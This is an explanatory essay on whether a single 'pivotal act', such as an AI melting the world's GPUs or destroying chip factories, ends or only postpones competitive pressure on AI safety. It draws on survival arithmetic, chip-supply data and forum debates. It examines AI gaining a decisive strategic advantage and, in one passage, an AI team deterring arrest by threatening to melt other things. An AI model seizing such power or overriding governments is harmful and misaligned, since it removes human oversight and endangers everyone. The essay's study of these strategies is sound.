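# Whether one decisive act ends competitive pressure on AI safety or only postpones it

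## Competitive pressure and the proposal to remove it with one act

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. It takes time, money and computing power, and sometimes means holding back a system that would sell. A developer that skips this work can move faster or get further than one that does it. Competitive pressure is the resulting incentive to cut back on safety. Even a company that wants to be careful has reason to fear that a less careful one will overtake it.

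Some writers on AI safety have proposed removing this pressure with one decisive act, usually called a "pivotal act". The first group to have an AI that is capable enough and safe enough would use it once to stop everyone else from building unsafe AI. Safe systems would then no longer have to keep up with unsafe ones. Critics reply that rivals would come back and someone would have to keep stopping them.

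### The safety penalty

The safety penalty, which researchers often call the "alignment tax", is how much more expensive, slower or less capable a safe AI system is than the best unsafe one. *Alignment Tax*, markovial's entry on the research site Alignment Forum, counts developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. With no penalty, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unsafe version. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date, since a safe system that matches its rivals on performance and cost can still lose if it arrives a year after them.

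OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the penalty's present size. The company had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. It estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. It also paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that in September the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Companies therefore sometimes hold back despite competitive pressure, but whether they will in the long run depends a good deal on how large the penalty is.

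### How a gap compounds

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gives a simple model of this in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital. He measures a system by two ratios, efficiency and safety. Efficiency compares the system's cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. Safety is the expected fraction of the system's output that the user captures, and the rest goes to whatever other ends the system pursues. In the simplest version, the amount the user ends up with is efficiency times safety.

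In a hypothetical example, a perfectly safe system runs at half the best available efficiency and leaves its user with 0.5 units of output. An unsafe system runs at full efficiency but diverts 30% of its output to ends that nobody chose, which leaves the user with 0.7. A user who cares only about returns picks the unsafe system. Christiano adds that some users may share the unsafe system's goals, or trade with someone who does.

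The effect of the diverted output compounds because people and systems reinvest what they earn. Resources in efficient but unsafe systems grow faster than resources in safe ones, and the human share of influence shrinks. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would multiply the unsafe sector's proportional influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average growth or with returns on capital.

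He does not show the calculation, but one can reproduce his range by assuming that ten times the productivity means ten times the growth rate. If the ordinary rate is 4% a year, the unsafe sector grows at 40% and is about 29 times as large after a decade (1.4^10). If the ordinary rate is 10%, the unsafe sector doubles every year and is 1,024 times as large after a decade (2^10). Strictly, one should then divide by the growth of everything else over the same decade, which lowers the figures to about 20 and 400 but does not change the conclusion.

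Even a small unsafe sector matters if it grows much faster than the safe one. If safe systems hold 99.9% of the world's resources and grow at 10% a year, while unsafe systems hold the rest and double every year, the unsafe systems catch up in under twelve years. If the unsafe sector were only about a tenth more productive, growing at 11% a year, catching up would take more than seven centuries.

Christiano gives society a good chance of coping if safe systems are only 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but doubts that it would cope if they were ten times less efficient. If the gap is small, regulation only has to hinder unsafe projects slightly, and many engineers' reluctance to work on them helps. A large gap would require tight and nearly universal controls, and he would be surprised if international politics produced them. He concludes that researchers gain more by raising safe systems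 from 10% to 90% of full efficiency than by raising them from 1% to 10%, and that they need not reach 100%.

These are one researcher's estimates, and he warns against relying on conclusions that depend closely on the model. Many people expect an AI to be either almost wholly safe or almost wholly unsafe. Still, the model gives a scale for judging OpenAI's 20%. If monitoring were the only source of lost efficiency and computing power the only input, a monitored system would run at about 83% efficiency, much closer to the gap Christiano thinks is manageable than to the tenfold gap. But monitoring is only one of the safeguards OpenAI describes, and nobody knows what resources it will take to make much stronger systems trustworthy.

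For this reason some researchers make competitiveness a condition that any alignment method has to meet. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal by four tests. Two concern alignment itself: whether the objective used in training is one that people would want a system to pursue, and whether training really produces a system that pursues it. The other two are these:

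- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training procedure without throwing that lead away?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI?

Hubinger's reason for the last two is that a proposal to do nothing would pass any test of safety but help nobody, since others would carry on as before. A proposal can pass the training test with a penalty as large as the leader's head start. One way a safe system could reduce the overall danger, Hubinger writes, is through "a decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in power so great that its holder could impose its will on the rest. A system might therefore not need to stay competitive in a market for decades if it could change the conditions of the contest early on.

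### The argument for a decisive act

The best-known statement of the case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Hubinger was a research fellow when he wrote his overview. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work, and he believes that an unaligned AGI of sufficient power would kill everyone. The steps that bear on competition are these:

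1. Soon after the first group can build such an AI, several others will be able to.
2. Persuasion and agreement will not stop all of them for good.
3. A safe AI that is too weak to stop them leaves the danger where it was.
4. So the first capable group must use its AI to do something that does stop them, while few others have the ability.

Yudkowsky claims that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. Chips are widely available and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so increasingly weak actors gain this ability with a smaller share of the world's computing power. He does not derive these numbers, and the direction of the trend is easier to defend than the two-year figure.

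In his view, joint restraint by the powerful "just delays this time limit", and only a severe halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth would lift it. Recent conduct at the leading labs partly supports this pessimism. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer pauses and others do not. OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom a year earlier. Its safety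 framework, quoted in Fortune (2025), says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt "common limits" on their models and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring them. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's data and offering to work on shared measures, but pointing out drawbacks in the measure Pachocki favored. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further and favors limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

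Persuasion has had some effect on the leading labs. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that persuasion fail somewhere, at some time. An agreement among today's leading labs would not bind a group that reaches their present level years later with cheaper chips and better methods.

The two writers also differ here. In Christiano's model, the unsafe sector does its harm by growing, so a small penalty delays that harm for a long time. If a single unsafe system can kill everyone, an effective safe method that adds little expense is not enough, because one careless builder can ignore it. The number of people able to build such a system then matters most.

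Yudkowsky argues that building a harmless AI is not enough, because a sponge is also harmless and does not prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In his view, the AI has to do something large enough to prevent that. His stock example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, which he offers as a rough measure of the power required and not as a plan. He denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning a use of AI that is safe because the AI is weak, yet powerful enough to keep every other project from causing a catastrophe. He argues that if people could do the job with abilities close to their own, they would not have to wait for AI to do it.

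### A smaller job for the AI

The proposal seems at first to make alignment easier in two ways. First, if the act works, no unsafe systems remain to compete with, so the safety penalty can be large as long as the AI is strong enough for its one job and ready before anyone else's. Christiano makes this point about a scenario where AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days or weeks. The first developer's safe AI could be ten times less efficient than an unsafe one and take ten weeks instead of one to gain control, which is a problem only if competitors are close behind. He thinks such a sudden jump is unlikely, and he is somewhat skeptical that an early project could take over the world or that it should.

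A task-limited AI would also need simpler goals than an AI that acted for humanity indefinitely, which would need a sound grasp of human values in general. Builders would give the task-limited AI one job, with bounds on the space, time and effort involved, and it would have no reason to go on once the job was done. It could stop to ask its operators when an instruction was unclear, and its builders could try to limit its abilities to what the job required. Describing a safe way to do one thing may be hard, but it looks easier than describing everything that people value.

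Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success. He would accept an AI that carried out the decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He requires neither proof of safety nor a full match with human values.

The task is still hard despite the lower bar. An AI that can stop every rival can also do enormous harm, so its safety must come from its design rather than from weakness. It must also work the first time it operates at a dangerous level, because nobody can repeatedly rehearse an act of that size. Yudkowsky also doubts that builders can limit the AI's abilities to the chosen job, because skills carry over to similar tasks, as a method for driving red cars also works for blue ones.

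Developers would train STEM AI, one of the eleven proposals, only on science, engineering and mathematics, and would check that it does not think about anything else, including people. Hubinger notes that the technology it produced could bring a decisive strategic advantage, which its holders could use to align more general systems. But the AI could not help with that work, because its safety depends on never modeling humans or the task of aligning AI with them. Its inventions might also make advanced AI easier for everyone to build without making it more likely to be safe, so a group could face more potential rivals than before even after succeeding at its limited task.

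That possibility affects whether the task is a limited one. Filling a tank or designing a drug comes to an end, but keeping everyone on Earth from building a certain kind of machine may not. Christiano's list of ways society might cope with a large safety penalty includes a single cautious project that preserves its lead "either indefinitely or until safe-and-efficient AI can be developed", and the difference between the two matters a great deal. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* similarly treats safety that can compete with very incautious actors and safety that lasts forever as separate goals, and requires neither for the alignment problem to count as solved. A decisive act is meant to make the competitive kind unnecessary. If no rival ever returns, safe AI no longer has to keep up with unsafe AI, but if rivals can return, whoever must keep them out may have to stay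 ahead of every project they mean to prevent for as long as anyone could start one.

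## What would count as ending the danger, and what as postponing it

The morning after a successful decisive act, no rival is building dangerous AI. What the act has achieved depends on the years that follow, and there are three possible outcomes:

- Ending: the danger from rivals stays near zero with no further effort by anyone.
- Enforced ending: the danger stays low only while someone keeps preventing rivals.
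- Postponement: the danger returns after some time whatever anyone does.

If everyone stopped guarding against rivals, an ending would still hold, but after an enforced ending someone would eventually start building again. In a postponement, rivals return even if the guarding continues, perhaps because a dangerous project has become too small to find.

An enforced ending can become an ending if the world changes so that enforcement can safely stop, or a postponement if the enforcers lose their ability to enforce. All three look alike at first, so people easily misunderstand each other. A supporter who says an act would "stop everyone else" could mean any of them. A critic who says it would "only delay" rivals may mean that the rivals will get past any enforcement, or merely that enforcement will be necessary. The second objection is much weaker, because a plan that needs enforcement could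 still work for centuries.

"Near zero" also needs a time span. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction, "is low and stays low". *What is existential security* explains that this does not require zero risk. The yearly risk must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable, because even a very low constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually.

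### The guarded definition

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference "a billion years later", so a useful delay is far from enough. He calls the term "guarded" and asks people not to stretch it, because he expects them to be tempted. Almost anyone can tell a story in which their work helps AI safety a little, and if a little help counted, the term would cover nearly everything.

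One of his examples is an AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only prove theorems its builders chose beforehand. It might greatly advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment. But other groups would go on building AI as before and the world would still be in danger, so he does not count it.

Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones disastrous, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A joker that kept any ace from ever appearing would decide the fate of the world, though not necessarily for the better. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal even though the dealing went on. A card that slowed the deal by 1% would not be pivotal, nor would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although he would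 find the latter highly desirable.

Postponing the danger is like dealing more slowly from a deck whose order is fixed. The first ace comes later, but its color is the same. Delay helps only if someone uses it to change the deck. The comparison doesn't cover an enforced ending, in which the dealing stops only because someone is restraining the dealer.

Alignment researchers have argued about the term on online forums. One participant complained that people were applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Another replied that such a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time to secure a lasting good outcome. If a second plan is sure to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, then an act that secures those six years is enough. Without a second plan, the act must allow delay for as long as anyone needs, and this participant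 thought that Yudkowsky's own examples did so. The term can therefore cover both a postponement with a good plan and an enforced ending with no time limit.

In a later exchange, a writer described an AI that shuts down every competing project but still buys little time, because pressures within the winning side force it to launch a more powerful AI soon. A critic objected to the writer's use of the term "pivotal act", saying that "something which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act". A third participant pointed to one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI runs copies of fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do a century of research in under four days, but they might still fail to solve alignment, and nothing in the example stops rival projects. Yudkowsky counts this as a pivotal act because it drastically improves the odds, and the critic accepted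 the correction.

A definition like this makes it true that every pivotal act buys enough time, even if no such act exists, because an act that buys too little time doesn't count as pivotal. If a skeptic showed that destroying the world's AI chips would hold rivals back for only five years, a defender could answer that destroying them is therefore not a pivotal act, which would leave the general claim intact. The important question is whether any feasible act qualifies, and as one participant noted, that may be impossible to know beforehand.

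Some researchers would rather drop the term. One critic argued that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and makes people look for heroic ones. In a nuclear power plant, most safety comes from many layers of defense and little from heroism. One reply was that advanced AI is a new kind of event, so general lessons about complex systems cannot rule out that it is an exception. The reply added that vague plans feel more hopeful than specific ones because nobody has checked whether they would work. Another participant said that many helpful-sounding plans do not end the dangerous period even when combined. The critic agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan leads to, a question that applies to a treaty or a set of modest safeguards as well as to a single act.

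### Survival when the risk repeats

*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) gives a simple model of why ending the danger matters. A fast takeoff is a rapid rise from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. If each AI project carries some risk of causing an existential catastrophe this way, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

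If ten projects a year each carry a 1% risk, the chance of surviving one year is 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the chance of surviving T years is about 0.9^T. No single project looks very dangerous, but the chance of surviving seven years is below one half.

Dewey finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination
- a sovereign AI, meaning one that acts in the world on its own authority
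- an AI-empowered project, meaning a group that uses AI to gain the power it needs
- some other decisive technological advantage

A strategy has to hold up when governments nationalize or restrict projects, and cope with projects that cannot or will not pay for safety. Each of the four strategies seems to leave somebody or something in place to block other projects, which would make the ending an enforced one unless safe methods also became so cheap that nobody wanted to use unsafe ones. Dewey (2014) was more cautious a year earlier, judging in the slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* that planning a complete solution was probably too hard. The slides instead suggest making future people better informed about the risks, better coordinated and more technically knowledgeable.

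The figures below use the same arithmetic for several scenarios. They are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the yearly risk and it is unlikely to stay constant.

| Assumed course of events | Survival over 20 years | Survival over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk every year | 12% | under 0.01% |
| Five-year stop, then 10% a year again | 21% | under 0.01% |
| Five-year stop, then 2% a year | 74% | 15% |
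| Enforcement that fails with a 1% chance each year | 82% | 37% |
| Enforcement whose chance of failure starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year | 92% | 90% |

A five-year stop that changes nothing else only postpones the danger. It removes five years of risk from the first twenty, so the chance of surviving them is 21% (0.9^15) instead of 12% (0.9^20). Afterward, humanity faces the same yearly risk as before, just five years later. If people use the five years to cut the later risk to 2% a year, survival over 20 years rises to 74% (0.98^15). Most of this gain comes from the lower risk, because a 2% risk with no stop would have given 67%. But a 2% yearly risk doesn't end the danger. Even with the five-year stop, it leaves only a 15% chance of surviving a century.

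Enforcement with a 1% yearly chance of failure does well over 20 years but badly over 100. The table treats every failure as a catastrophe, which may be too harsh. If a failure instead brought back the old 10% yearly risk, and nobody restored the enforcement, survival would be about 90% over 20 years and 41% over a century. The gentler assumption makes little difference in the long run.

In the last row, the chance of survival levels off at about 90% because the yearly risks add up to only about 10%, no matter how many years we count. Anders Sandberg notes more generally, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, that humanity can survive indefinitely if the risk declines fast enough. An enforced ending could therefore last, but its enforcers would have to keep getting better at their work.

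Sandberg also separates state risks, which continue for as long as a situation lasts, from transition risks, which occur once. A decisive act is a transition risk taken to lower a state risk. If the act had a 30% chance of causing the catastrophe itself but otherwise ended the danger for good, the chance of survival would be 70% at any later date. With enforcement that carried no initial risk but had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of survival would fall below 70% after 36 years. A large risk can therefore be worth taking to end the danger permanently, but it is much harder to justify if the state risk remains.

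### What waiting adds and costs

The five-year stop in the table is somewhat generous because it assumes that nothing goes wrong in those five years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) represents an AI lab in more detail. In its account, danger comes partly from operating the current model and partly from advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second kind, and only while it lasts. Knowledge from safety research reduces both kinds for every later model.

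In Gan's main scenario, AI develops at full speed for 18 months, from automating software engineering to dominating top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start reduces it to 40%. The calculation uses cumulative hazard, H, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). It goes as follows:

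1. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.
2. Each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so twelve months leave about 36% of it, or 0.493.
3. Waiting adds 0.018, because the existing model stays in use.
4. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% probability.

The improvement depends on the 8.3%, which nobody has measured. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, and chose the 8.3% so that the result would match the organization's 40% estimate. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk would be about 57% if the lab learned half as much per month during the pause. If the lab learned nothing, the risk would be about 76%, slightly higher than without a pause.

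Gan's main model also counts danger only until the AI dominates top experts, on the assumption that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. The end of the danger is therefore assumed in the model. If the danger continued after that point, or if rivals could later start developing AI towards the same level, the 40% would cover only the first part of the danger.

Waiting has other drawbacks too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines them from the standpoint of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favor short delays, because fast progress soon completes the work and slow progress means that waiting achieves little. He also cites a simpler rule from an earlier model by Binder, that waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves, in proportion,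 faster than the background danger accumulates. If the background risk is 1% a year, another year is worth waiting if it would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 84%, a proportional gain of 5%, but not once the yearly gain falls below 1%. How good an outcome a postponement can bring therefore depends on how long safety research keeps making progress.

### The time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related conclusion about much longer periods in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts from a model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, and with a 0.1% risk, nearly a thousand.

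Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risk unchanged. The gain is f times v, whatever the original risk. Removing a 20% risk completely for one century raises the value of the future from four centuries to five. The gain is only one century because the survivors face the same danger in the next. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth N centuries. If rivals were the only danger, an act that held them off for only a hundred years would be worth one century by this measure. That is a large gain, but not the astronomical one that people often claim for reducing such risks.

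The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In this view, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall to a low level if humanity gets through. Surviving the present then gives access to a very long future. Thorstad accepts the logic and works out what it requires. He takes a 20% risk per century during the perils and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth:

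- If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the action is worth 16 centuries.
- If the later risk is 1%, it is worth only 1.6 centuries.
- If the later risk is 0.1% but the perils last twenty centuries, it is worth 0.4.

The dangerous period must therefore be short, and the risk afterwards very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has good reason to make large sacrifices to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

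Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a drop in risk: growing wisdom, richer societies spending more on safety, and the settlement of space. He finds none strong enough. He leaves aside a fourth possibility, that AI could put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Some versions of a decisive act aim at roughly that, so his paper does not refute them. His two conditions still apply to them, and an act that only postpones the danger does not meet the second.

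*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that a small chance of success may be enough. It argues that a very long future would be so valuable that reducing risk now is worthwhile unless the chance of ever bringing risk down to essentially zero is itself essentially zero. Thorstad has answered similar objections by saying that a drop in risk is worth far less if the risk flares up from time to time than if it stays low. He also thinks that few quantities rise for a while, then drop to almost nothing and remain there forever, so anyone who expects this needs a specific argument for it. An enforced ending with occasional lapses would fit the pattern of flare-ups he describes.

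Some people who take the time of perils seriously think risk per century is the wrong measure. They compare building advanced AI to raising a sail, because a sailor may fall overboard while doing it but only has to do it once. A critic replied that nuclear weapons do not fit this pattern, because they have been a danger ever since their invention. Rivalry adds another difficulty because each new AI project takes the risk again, which is why the risk keeps recurring in Dewey's model. A decisive act would end the danger only if the first group's success made every later attempt either safe or impossible.

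## What each proposed act would remove and what it would leave

An act could make later attempts impossible only by removing something that AI builders need and cannot replace. Builders need AI chips, chip factories, trained models to start from, published methods, skilled people and a motive. The acts in the literature differ mainly in which of these they remove. The table covers five of those acts, assuming that each works as intended.

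| Act | What goes | What stays | How soon rivals recover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying AI chips once | Existing chips | Factories, models, methods, people, motive | 9 to 18 months for the whole stock, sooner for one project | Postponement, unless someone repeats it |
| A system that keeps destroying AI chips | Existing and new chips | Factories, models, methods, people, motive | Not while the system works | Enforced ending |
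| Destroying chip factories | The supply of new chips | Existing chips, models, methods, people, motive | Current projects never stop; new chips return in 3 to 5 years or more | Postponement, unless someone repeats it |
| Running copies of researchers at high speed | The shortage of research time | Everything rivals have | Rivals never stop | None of the three by itself |
| Using AI demonstrations to bring about regulation | The freedom to build dangerous AI | Everything physical, and the knowledge | As soon as enforcement lapses | Enforced ending at best |

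### Destroying AI chips

In September 2021, Yudkowsky explained his stock example, melting the world's GPUs, in an online conversation with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, about the difficulty of alignment. In the example, an AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread across the planet and melt only GPUs.

Yudkowsky offers this act only as an illustration. Other acts would be easier to carry out safely, because machines loose in the open world would meet endless complicated details, and the AI would have to handle them all correctly. He said he had a different act in mind, which he did not name, that would be easier to align but also far from politically acceptable. His example is specific enough to test against the three definitions, unlike the unnamed act.

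Suppose first that the machines destroyed every AI chip on Earth once and then stopped. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. That total had tripled within the year, so chips sold in 2025 accounted for about 13 million of the 20 million. At that pace, factories could replace the full 20 million in about 18 months.

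Replacing the lost chips would probably take less time than building up the original stock did. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now doubles every nine months. If that growth continued, about nine months of sales would match the computing power of all the chips sold before. This assumes that losing the chips would not disrupt the factories that make them.

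A single rival would need only a small part of the world's stock of AI chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A government that claimed the first chips to leave the factories could equip a project of OpenAI's size within months. The data centers and their power supplies would remain. Trained models are files, so copies would survive in ordinary storage, and builders could resume where they had stopped. They would probably also be more motivated, because they would know that someone was able and willing to destroy their hardware.

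A single strike merely postpones the danger unless those who carry it out can repeat it, in which case it is the first step in enforcing an end to the danger.

The second version of the act leaves the machines in place. In a 2021 online discussion, one participant argued that melting GPUs would count as pivotal if the machines also stopped anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas a single strike would cause only a brief and costly delay.

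Others doubted that the machines would keep working as intended. Ordinary processors can do much of the same calculation as AI chips. Chip designers would study how the machines distinguished forbidden chips from permitted ones, and might design an AI chip that passed as harmless. A project could also spread its work over many small computers. The machines could respond by destroying more kinds of computer, but supply chains and much of the economy depend on those computers. One participant described this as a curve, where each additional computer destroyed slows AI a little more and does a little more damage to everything else.

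A defender conceded that further moves might be necessary, and answered that anyone with such machines could make them. That is reasonable, but it means the act would last only through continued enforcement. The factories, methods and people would remain, so chips would stay gone only if something kept removing them. A machine would have to watch what rivals build, work out how they are evading the rules, and respond for as long as anyone kept trying.

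The owners of the machines would also have to keep control of them. Another participant expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate its AI as soon as it acted. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt every GPU could also melt other things, or credibly threaten to, which would presumably deter an arrest. In that case, the team's power over governments would have to last as long as the ban.

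### Destroying chip factories

In the same discussion, one participant judged that destroying every chip factory on Earth would be "borderline" under Yudkowsky's definition. Another thought it would fall short, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their methods so much that the old chips were enough, and the world wouldn't obviously be any safer. Someone replied that ten years would matter a great deal if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, because people would have 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment.

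The participants were guessing at the delay, and figures from the chip industry suggest a shorter one of three to five years, at least for the first factory. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, said there were "no shortcuts" and that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production.

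Other figures are lower, but most of them cover less of the process. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) examined the roughly 635 factories that companies built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to production, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. Many of those factories were simpler than a leading one today, and the average leaves out the time between first production and full production. Semiconductor Digest gives about 20 months for one very large factory in Taiwan, compared with 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. The American figure includes permits and design, which a government in a hurry could shorten.

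These builders could all buy equipment from suppliers that were still in business. The most important is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that a machine arrives more than a year after it is ordered, and that ASML plans to make about 65 of its main type this year. ASML is also cutting the time to build and test each one from 22 weeks to 15 or 16.

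If the act destroyed the machines inside the factories, ASML alone would have to replace them all. It plans to raise its capacity by 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. If output of these machines grew at the same rate, ASML would make about 260 in three years for the whole world. Full recovery might therefore take much longer than five years, but the first customers would get their machines earlier.

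Recovery would be slower still if the act also destroyed the toolmakers. ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consultancy BCG and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, considers what it would take for every major region to make all its own chips. It estimates that recreating chip design, design software and manufacturing equipment would take 5 to 15 years of research before anyone could sell a product.

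A region in that position is learning the technology for the first time. After a decisive act, the engineers who had built the old machines would still know how to build them, which should shorten the work, but no intact industry elsewhere could supply parts. The range is therefore a rough guide at best.

A lack of money would probably not prevent recovery. BCG and SIA estimate the initial investment at $900 billion to $1,225 billion for all regions together, and $175 billion to $250 billion for China alone. That would meet only 2019 demand, but Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

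The larger weakness of this act is that it leaves the existing chips running, so rivals could keep working without interruption. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. They could more than double their share by buying or renting the rest, without any new chips. Better methods would also let them do more with the same hardware. Destroying the factories would limit how far current projects can grow for a few years, but only an act that also destroyed the chips would cause an actual pause.

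### Speeding up research

In the example of the fifty copied researchers, all of this hardware stays in place. In Yudkowsky's version, a developer has an AI that is very good at molecular engineering but is not allowed to model human minds in detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs the copies at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI has to design the device without simulating whole brains as tests. The copied researchers then work on alignment.

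In this example, the AI does only the engineering, and people do the thinking about AI. Ngo had suggested a more direct decisive act, in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considers both more dangerous than engineering. A group able to do that safely would be wiser to use a less dangerous AI for some other act first.

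Yudkowsky told Ngo that the period in which only a few actors had AGI would last between three months and two years in the best case. At 10,000 times normal speed, the copies would experience three months as 2,500 years and two years as 20,000. Fifty researchers could do between 125,000 and a million person-years of work before the period ended. Rivals would still reach dangerous AI on the same date, but the researchers would no longer be short of time.

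That holds only for work the copies can do by thinking. If they needed to train a large model for a month to test an idea, they would wait more than 800 years of their own time for the result. Much of today's alignment research consists of such experiments, so the real gain could be far smaller than calculated. The copies might also quarrel over such a long time.

Even a complete solution would at first exist in only one laboratory, while rivals kept using their own methods. If the solution removed the safety penalty, only careless builders would still make unsafe systems. If it didn't, someone would have to use it to stop the rivals, which would be a second decisive act. We therefore can't place the copying example under any of the three definitions until we know what the research produces. The example is also the only act in the table that could reduce the demand for unsafe AI, because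 the others don't change the reasons for building it.

### Persuading governments

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed a less forceful route in 2022. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI. It can show these to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible or worrying, and the outsiders can then help bring about regulation.

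A government ban on using chips to build dangerous AI would leave every chip and factory in place. Other uses could continue, so the ban would do much less economic damage than machines that melt the chips. But rivals would have nothing to rebuild. If an important government stopped enforcing the ban, projects on its territory could restart immediately, with all the chips that factories had made in the meantime.

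An earlier version of Yudkowsky's definition classed "unified world government with powerful monitoring regime" as a borderline case and events such as preventing all hostile superintelligences as clearly pivotal. In the nice case, according to that version, the prevention of hostile superintelligences would be only temporary. If both worked, a monitoring regime and a permanent swarm of machines would each keep rivals out until it was safe to stop. They differ in how reliable they would be, what other damage they would do and who would be in charge.

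### How planning an act affects the race

Critch's main argument is about the years before any act. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed, for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky, that the first group with AGI should forcibly shut down the others. Critch shares their fear of what other projects would build if the world allowed them to continue. But he argues that the first group should not use its AGI to destroy those projects' hardware, because it is not the only group able to stop them.

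Critch also thinks that merely intending to carry out such an act causes harm and increases the competitive pressure it is meant to end. Other developers would learn of the plan, for instance from departing staff, and would fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would believe that only the winner of the race would survive, and would take more risks to win. The group with the plan would find it hard to cooperate with others and would come to distrust its own new recruits. Once it had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use the system before somebody shut the project down. Critch added that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy.

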